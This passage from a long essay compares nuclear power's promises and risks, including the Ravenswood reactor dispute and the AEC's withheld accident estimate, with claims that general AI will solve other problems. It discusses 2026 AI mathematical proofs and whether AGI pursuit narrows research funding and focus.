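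The company wanted the plant close to its customers to save a lot of money on power lines, which cost about $3 million a mile in the city because many of them had to run underground. A reactor would also avoid adding to the city's air pollution and would keep running during a coal strike. For safety, the company would rely on a containment building with two steel shells inside five and a half feet of concrete, rather than on distance. The company's chairman, Harland Forbes, argued that the number of neighbours shouldn't matter: "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not".

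Many neighbours disagreed. Between 250 and 300 of them came through sleet and snow to a meeting at a Queens church in February 1963, where they loudly applauded the borough president for opposing the plant. Most people who wrote to the AEC objected to a reactor in a city, but few opposed nuclear power elsewhere. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the Joint Committee he "would not dream of living in the Borough of Queens" if it had a large reactor. Glenn Seaborg, then the chairman, replied in a speech that November that he "would live next door to the atom."

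Seaborg expected great benefits from cheap nuclear energy, so his confidence fits the results of the affect experiments. But it may instead have come from his decades of study as a nuclear chemist. The AEC's regulatory staff, who worked under him, were not persuaded. Their computer calculations indicated that people nearby could receive more radiation than the guidelines allowed even if every safety device worked. A city reactor would have to release almost no radiation in an accident, and the staff saw no way to prove that one could meet that requirement.

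Consolidated Edison withdrew the application in January 1964, saying that it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. A member of the AEC's safety committee noted that this was inconsistent with the company's statements about the high cost of bringing electricity into the city. Walker thinks the regulators' doubts were a major reason for the withdrawal, and perhaps the decisive one. The company was willing to take the risk, but the people who would have borne it had a public hearing and regulators who shared some of their doubts. The villagers of Point Hope had fewer ways to object, and the people downwind of Sedan had hardly any.

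The regulators reasonably answered Forbes that an accident is just as likely in the country, but evacuating a few thousand people is much easier than evacuating several million. In early 1965 they proposed ruling out large cities until there had been about ten more years of experience with reactors. The commissioners declined to announce such a policy, although in practice the AEC kept reactors out of the most crowded places.

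### The accident estimate that the AEC withheld

Meanwhile the Brookhaven scientists were revising their 1957 estimate, because the Price-Anderson Act would expire in 1967 and reactors had become much larger. They calculated that the worst accident at a 1,000-megawatt plant could kill as many as 45,000 people, do $17 billion of damage and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. They left the death estimate out of their drafts because they thought it was too uncertain and would cause alarm.

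A contractor studied records of about 1,500 reactor-years of operation and concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor per year. If *n* reactor-years pass without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the yearly probability at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*, and 3/1,500 is one in 500. The contractor thought the true chance was smaller, but the records were too short to prove it.

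The results put the AEC in an awkward position. A frightening estimate would help opponents of nuclear power, but a reassuring one would suggest that the companies no longer needed the liability cap. In March 1965, Commissioner John Palfrey warned his colleagues that they would appear to be calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers and operators to assume. He wanted to publish the new estimates.

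The AEC instead sent the Joint Committee a short letter saying that a major accident had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report. When an opponent of nuclear power asked for the new study, Palfrey himself replied that no new report existed. Congress extended the law for ten years. Because the AEC had not told the public that an accident could kill 45,000 people, the public's silence is not evidence that people accepted the risk.

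### The Faustian bargain

In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972), an article in *Science*, Alvin Weinberg wrote that "we nuclear people" had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered inexhaustible energy from breeder reactors, and in return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. Someone would have to run the reactors carefully and guard the waste for much longer than most governments have lasted.

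Weinberg thought the energy was well worth the burden of guarding the waste, so he fits the pattern of accepting a large risk for a large promise. He also wrote that nuclear experts could not make the choice for everyone else. But even people living in 1972 could not make it for everyone affected, because much of the energy would go to them, while their descendants would have to guard the waste whether they liked the bargain or not. The break-even formula has the same weakness here, over centuries, as it does in the case of the liability cap.

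Critics of this kind of caution reply that fear of reactors did more harm than the reactors, because electricity companies burned coal instead. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity Generation and Health*, estimated that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. Their figure for nuclear power, including accidents at work, was about 0.07. A 1,000-megawatt plant running 90% of the time generates nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year, which at those rates would mean roughly 190 deaths a year from coal or about one every two years from nuclear power.

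The difference remains even with the AEC's unpublished estimates. If a reactor had a one in 500 chance each year of killing 45,000 people, it would kill 90 people a year on average, about half as many as the coal plant. Both numbers were meant as upper limits. A reactor in the middle of New York might have killed more, and the average number of deaths leaves out the evacuations and abandoned land after an accident.

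Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. Their result depends on the assumption that fossil fuels, mainly coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity. The estimate does not show that fear stopped companies from building more reactors, since high construction costs and slower growth in demand also discouraged them. Some of the caution probably also helped keep nuclear deaths low.

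The comparison with coal is a better argument for accepting the risks of nuclear power than the promise of unlimited energy. It assumes only that a reactor replaces a coal plant, and anyone can check it against death rates. The Atomic Energy Commission had reason to make the comparison in the 1960s, when Consolidated Edison was already citing air pollution as an argument for its proposed Ravenswood reactor. But Walker found that in the spring of 1965 the commission's representatives informally agreed not to attack coal plants for polluting the air, and in exchange coal lobbyists agreed not to attack reactors as unsafe.

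## Why is general AI said to be the technology that solves the rest?

Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) promise a machine that would invent other technologies itself. Nuclear power was promised only as a source of almost free energy, and people would still have had to invent the things that used it.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one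 early. His wartime colleague Alan Turing had been gloomier, predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

People often quote Good without his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as a Roanoke College course page does. That condition left the hardest part of the problem to the machine. He also thought such machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because their existence would cause new problems. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge repeated this forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

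### Solving intelligence first

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to "solve everything else". This is the purest form of the claim because it covers every problem and makes intelligence the one to work on first.

In a June 2025 interview with Wired, Hassabis said that AGI could solve "root-node problems", such as disease and energy, whose solutions make many others possible. In his example, if AI found a way to make fusion energy almost free, countries could afford to desalinate seawater and would no longer have to compete for water. Weinberg had made nearly the same argument in 1966, but about fission and without AI as the first step. The Cleveland utility's objection about the cost of the power station still applies.

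OpenAI's founders were more guarded. When they announced the company in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Their 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed the company to making it benefit everyone, but the charter did not list any problems that AGI would solve.

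Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later went much further, writing in *Reflections* in January 2025 that "With superintelligence, we can do anything else." In *The Gentle Singularity* that June, he adapted Lewis Strauss's phrase to say that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach. But he also wrote that people could in theory have anything else if they had abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance. Good governance is a large condition that covers much of what Richard Meier had accused the planners of giant nuclear complexes of neglecting, such as law and local customs.

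### What Amodei promised, and the limits he listed

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the promise in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment, and it would run as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His later essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same definition.

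Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or read genomes, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments or luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many very able researchers could work on them at once. He therefore expects at least ten times as many discoveries a year, leading to the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years.

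The argument about skill is the weakest part of the case. Successful researchers also attract better laboratories, more money and better students, so they might keep making discoveries even if they were no cleverer than their colleagues. The CRISPR example is more convincing because the missing step was an idea.

Amodei also rejects the idea that AI would solve every problem within days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but not enough data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow change, sometimes for good reasons. Finally, no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics.

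How much these limits matter depends on how much of a project's time is spent on thinking. If thinking takes a fraction *f* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(*f*/*s* + 1 − *f*) times faster. If thinking takes half the time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed. A project can become ten times faster only if everything except thinking takes no more than a tenth of the original time.

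Amodei answers that better ideas could reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and that millions of copies of an AI could run many projects at once. Running projects in parallel produces more discoveries each year, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them, and it requires more laboratories. Amodei accepts that some delay is unavoidable, so he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into one year. The economist Benjamin Jones opened a 2026 paper on AI by quoting Amodei's question about how much, and how soon, being smarter helps with a given task.

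Clinical trials are a good test of the prediction. Amodei argues that most trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. But COVID was also so common that the trials quickly had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups, whereas a trial of a drug against ageing has to wait for people to age. Amodei recognizes this problem and hopes that biologists will find measurements that show early whether such a drug is working.

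### A machine that does research

Even with these limits, the case for putting AGI first is stronger than it was for nuclear power or cybernetics. Research in every field is partly intellectual work, so a machine that could do this work would contribute directly to medicine, energy and farming. Cheap electricity only made some of their inputs cheaper. The machine would also help design better AI, whereas a breeder reactor makes more fuel but doesn't help design better reactors.

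Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares this to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without any outside technology (*Import AI 458*, 2026). He writes that this class of technology has never existed before. If he is right, the failures of earlier promises are weaker evidence against this promise than they seem.

Mathematical results in 2026 supported the argument sooner than most experts expected. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) recalls suggesting at the time that such results might remain rare. On 1 September, he told a colleague that he would write about AI and mathematics again once AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry prizes of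 $1 million each. Both thought that might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the equations that describe fluid flow.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also pointed out that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on several thousand.

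The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Skilled forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one more Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

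Claude worked with Alpöge, who decided where to look, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with an important suggestion late in the proof. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That autumn, Anthropic also reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of a major new algorithm with no human input.

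Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Yudkowsky also thinks this result is stronger evidence than the earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test. Critics could dismiss the earlier results as famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Williams, by contrast, considers the possibility that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

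The main difference between the two cases is probably how long it takes to test an answer. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand at a problem is correct. In mathematics, a model can make a thousand attempts, and Lean can be used to reject the bad ones. If each attempt instead needs a two-month experiment, a laboratory that runs them one after another will take more than 160 years to test all thousand. A better model would need fewer attempts, and a larger laboratory could run several at once, but rejecting a wrong answer would still take longer than it does in Lean.

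### A proof is not always a solution

Computer scientists have their own version of the idea that solving one problem would solve the rest. P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium problems, is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check an answer to a problem can always find one quickly too. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke from 2000 that anyone who proved P = NP would win $7 million instead of $1 million, because they could use the result to solve the other six. P versus NP is still open, but AI has begun to solve the other Millennium problems without a proof that P = NP. Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, few practical problems still seem to need P = NP.

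The joke leaves out the difference between solving a problem in theory and being able to use the solution. That difference became very clear in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, all hold. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm would still need exponential time on the hardest cases, at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant *c* above zero.

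*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces *c* with a quantity proportional to log log *n* / √(log *n*). This quantity shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the hypothesis is false. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

But the quantity shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant in front, it is 1 at 65,536 variables, which saves nothing. It falls only to a half at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the refutation paper's own settings, that the faster of that paper's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. Fortnow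 predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method programmers already use.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has also changed little outside mathematics so far. Within mathematics, it secured hundreds of results that researchers had already proved by assuming the hypothesis. But Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, doubts that it will change many people's lives or produce a new technology soon, though he says nobody can foresee every use of a deep result.

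Mathematicians also wanted an explanation. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that a real proof has to give people insight that they can share. By that definition, the problem is not finished. But the checks leave no serious doubt that the theorem is true, so mathematicians can look for a shorter explanation with more confidence. AI might help them find it.

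### Work that a computer cannot check

Solving most of the problems on Hassabis's and Amodei's lists requires producing something physical, such as a drug or a power station. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will keep the effects of AI gradual. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve very quickly while the other two remain slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays. They still think AI is important, and they call electricity a normal technology too.

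A supporter of AGI can reply that AI might also design the products and plan the reorganization, and it could certainly help with both. But a hospital that doesn't trust a new system will want to see it work on real patients first, and a better plan doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether those patients recover or die.

Amodei points to AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialized system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle for AI in biology. It did much better than people had done with decades of careful physical modelling, though he admits that it is a narrow tool for a narrow field.

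Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or make it better. Amodei answers that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out. This is a good answer to the objection about data, but the cells in those experiments would grow no faster, and a new drug would still have to be safe and effective in people.

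AI may also struggle with some work done entirely on a computer. Williams imagines models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but have trouble planning a wedding or producing a podcast.

The difficulty of checking some kinds of work would explain such a gap. Lean can reject a false proof, but no program can reliably detect that a report has missed the main point. A model might stop at its first attempt, and people would have to read the report to find any faults, which they might not agree on.

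People can also be slow to adopt an invention that works. Amodei gives the example of nuclear power, which he says regulation or misplaced fear has limited. He expects medicine to do better, because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they have been developed. If he is right, the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will matter less in medicine than in most industries, although new drugs will still have to go through trials first.

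By December 2026, AI could solve some problems almost alone if people could state them exactly and a computer could check the answer. These included famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, though AI failed at most of the ones it tried. In biology, it could answer some important questions, such as what shape a protein has, but researchers still needed laboratories and patients to find out whether a drug worked. There was less reason to expect AI to succeed alone where nobody could check an answer quickly, as when choosing which research questions matter.

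With political problems, people often disagree about what would count as a solution. An AI system could design a cheaper desalination plant for two countries that share a river. It could also propose a fair way to divide the river's water, but both governments would still have to accept it.

### Why the evidence does not settle the argument

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about AGI largely because they disagree about history. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological progress usually follows. Knowing how today's models work only partly answers these questions, so Fisher and Severini doubt that AI researchers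 are the only relevant experts.

Some transformationalists have thought that history made the outcome inevitable. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more careful, accepting that each technology eventually stops improving quickly but arguing that a new one always takes over and that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claims only that a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible.

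Fisher and Severini wrote before the results of 2026, which have answered part of their first question. A machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis can clearly do intellectual work of the highest difficulty, whether or not it is intelligent in some deeper sense. The results also proved wrong many forecasters who had expected slower progress, including some leading mathematicians.

The path of progress remains an open question. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from electricity and expect decades of reorganization. Good and Clark think that a machine able to improve itself has no real precedent, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide. The proofs of 2026 don't settle the disagreement, because a computer could check them without anyone running a clinical trial, building a factory or changing a law.

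## Has the pursuit of general AI narrowed other research?

If AI will soon do most research, it could be reasonable for governments to spend less on other science in the meantime and for scientists to drop problems that AI handles badly. The money going into AI is large enough to cause concern. According to plans listed in Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to make up to $740 billion of capital investments that year, mostly in data centres. That sum is about 85 times the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities.

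Very little of the $740 billion would otherwise have gone to science. A company that cancelled a data centre would probably return the money to its shareholders, buy another company or build something else it could sell. Congress could tax the companies and spend the proceeds on laboratories, but it could have done so before the AI boom too.

Companies compete with universities for researchers and computers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) points out that even top research universities have a fraction of the computing power that many companies use. An academic who wants to experiment on the largest models may have to join a company or ask one for access.

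### Two years of federal budgets

Public money is a better place to look for crowding out, because agencies divide a limited budget among the sciences. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that President Trump's request for the 2026 fiscal year would have cut the NSF by more than half while holding AI and quantum research at the previous year's level. AI's share of federal research would have risen with no increase in its funding. But FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) recounts that Congress largely rejected the request, and that the president then asked for nearly the same cut again.

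| Fiscal year | President's request for the NSF | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Cut of 55.8% | Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the NSF about $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | Cut of 54.7%, to $3.96 billion | House appropriators backed a 20% cut and Senate appropriators a modest increase |

*Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) gives 11 December 2026 as the deadline for settling the 2027 figures. As of early December, Congress had not settled them.

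Under the 2027 budget request, the NSF would award about 2,100 grants, down from 5,800 in 2025, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. The request would give priority to AI, quantum science, biotechnology and nuclear technology, and would close the NSF's social science directorate.

The details of the budget request do not fit a plan to put AI ahead of everything else, though it looks like one. Scientific American reported that the request would increase funding for applied AI research at the defence and energy departments but cut funding for the NSF's basic AI research by 32%. An administration that expected AI to solve most other problems would have little reason to cut research on AI itself. The budget document justified the AI money as a way to keep the United States "on the cutting edge", an argument about national leadership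 rather than about curing diseases or ending scarcity.

The NSF's troubles are also older than the AI boom. Joel Widder, who has advocated for the agency for much of his career, argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that it has been losing standing in the executive branch for twenty years, although the appropriations committees never stopped defending it. If he is right, the White House would probably have wanted to cut the agency even without any promises about AI.

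### The Genesis Mission

There is a stronger case that the Genesis Mission, a White House programme led by the Energy Department, has taken money from other science. The White House announced it in November 2025, without a defined budget, to promote American dominance in AI and the use of AI in research. In July 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. If both happen, research that does not use AI will have less money.

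Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The awards so far are much smaller than the pledge. The main round, in October 2026, was worth $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). It brought the first year's total to 297 projects, by the Department of Energy's count (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

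It is hard to tell from an AI programme's budget how much other science it displaces. A chemist who wins a Genesis grant to search for better catalysts with AI is still doing chemistry, and may have been planning the same project anyway. In the 1960s, Soviet officials created cybernetics institutes partly by renaming computer centres, and American scientists now have a similar reason to mention AI in their proposals. The scientists who would lose out are those with no use for AI in their work, such as a biologist who needs a boat to count fish.

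The White House first proposed halving the NSF's budget in May 2025, six months before it announced Genesis, so the cut was probably not meant to pay for Genesis. The $5 billion is better evidence of crowding out, but only within research budgets that Congress has so far mostly protected.

### Which questions researchers study

Researchers might crowd into the same few topics even if every field kept its budget. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) looks for this within AI. It picks out the AI papers from 1.84 million in an online archive and uses a statistical model to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics.

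They measured diversity in several ways. One measure takes each pair of topics, multiplies the two topics' shares of the research by the distance between them, and adds up the results. With two topics at a distance of 1, the total is 0.25 if each has half the research but only 0.09 if one has 90%.

By this measure, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 with the spread of deep learning, the method based on large artificial neural networks that is behind today's leading models. Diversity stopped rising in 2017, but the research did not narrow. The field was growing extremely fast during this stagnation, and more than half of the AI papers appeared after 2018.

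In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. When the researchers compared individual organizations and allowed for how much each published, the difference was often too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the narrowest research came from Stanford and MIT as well as Google and Microsoft. Companies concentrated on subjects like advertising, recommendation systems and chips, while universities did more on medicine, law and ethics.

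Klinger and his co-authors worried that deep learning would become locked in, as the light-water reactor had. But companies that sell advertisements and chips have an obvious reason to study both, whether or not they believe in AGI. The study also covers only the years up to 2020, before ChatGPT and most of the spending on large models.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature later accepted, examines scientists who use AI as a tool. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 of these as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

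Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of subjects than the others, measured by how far batches of papers spread out in a 768-dimensional space where similar papers are close together. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

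The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they cannot have narrowed science as a whole by anything close to that much, though the trend could matter more as AI spreads. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. They compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious people may still be quicker to take up a new tool.

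The researchers tested several explanations for the crowding. The priorities of funding agencies had almost nothing to do with where scientists adopted AI, but the amount of available data mattered a great deal. Many of the papers also used older statistical methods that are clearly not steps towards AGI. These findings are evidence against the idea that scientists were pursuing a grand promise. They adopted AI where it was most useful, as they might any new tool.

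*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Papers that used AI tended to be more novel and to be cited more, and those that adapted AI to the needs of a field did especially well on some measures. Research could still be narrowing, because a hundred laboratories could each do something new with the same large collection of protein data while few people study organisms that lack such data.

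AlphaFold is a leading example of AI research helping another science. A company whose declared aim was general intelligence paid for it, and in 2022 gave away the predicted shapes of about 200 million proteins. Biologists could hardly have paid for these predictions from their own budgets. But AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out and adding to a public database, largely with public money. A government that cut such experiments because it expected AI to replace them would also cut the supply of data needed to train future systems like AlphaFold.

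### One goal for a whole field

Researchers can also waste money and time by pursuing the wrong goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a poor main goal for AI research, and describe six "traps" that this goal makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word for different goals | Journalists and marketers repeat claims about AGI as if everyone agreed on what it meant |
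| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers called it "imagination" when a model linked objects to a wider visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice about values as purely technical | Some researchers propose a "universal" measure of intelligence without asking which abilities are worth having |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt | Researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark that says little about real use |
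| Generality debt | People use a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Engineers cannot define normal operating conditions for a system that is supposed to do anything |
| Normalized exclusion | A few people choose the goals for everyone | OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI meant a system able to earn $100 billion in profits |

They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one general one, spreading computing power more evenly among those goals, and giving a larger role to other disciplines and to the people AI affects.

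The best defence of AGI as a goal is that researchers can define it better. Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI, similar to those used for automated driving, so that people could specify which level they meant and its risks. Discussing this proposal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work might avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word has attracted too much hype for a careful definition to rescue it.

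The objection about vagueness is fair, and the $100 billion definition shows how far a company's working goal can drift from its public one. But most of the traps would exist even if nobody had heard of AGI. Researchers would still chase benchmark scores to advance their careers. The paper's history of deep learning supports both sides, since researchers neglected that method for decades while industry backed expert systems, which had much narrower aims. And a vague goal evidently did not stop the companies from producing exact results, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026.

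### What mathematicians want from a proof

Those proofs led to the most prominent dispute so far about whether AI companies are pursuing the wrong goal. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that solving a famous problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

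Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but while looking at the differences between successive cubes he discovered a pattern that helped him understand polynomials years later. For most of history, a person who solved a famous problem had almost certainly learned something new by doing so. If a machine solves it, people can get the answer without learning much. Supervisors also choose problems to train their students, and a student gains less from a problem that a machine can solve overnight.

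Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the AI industry's belief that automating proofs is a key to more general reasoning. On that view, a famous problem is mainly a test of a company's model, and the company has little reason to explain the answer once the model has solved it.

Terence Tao, who signed the declaration, had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* quotes Tao's later complaint that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". By mid-September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures.

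Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign. He thinks mathematicians differ in temperament. Some solve problems to understand. Others, including him, want understanding partly to solve problems, and he did not want to tell them they were wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Some earlier human proofs ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb.

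The signatories were warning about the future and did not try to measure any damage, but Gowers describes a case from his own work. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then learned to prove theorems without any of the group's insights, which removed one of its main reasons for existing. Gowers still thinks the question of how people find proofs is worth studying. Nobody took money from his group to pay for AGI, but when a faster method succeeds, a slower one can become harder to justify, even when the slower one would have taught people more.

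### Betting on AI instead of climate goals

The most open recommendation by a prominent supporter to put AI first concerns climate change. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, told a conference in Washington that the world would not meet its climate goals anyway. He accepted that AI's demand for electricity would be a problem, but said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

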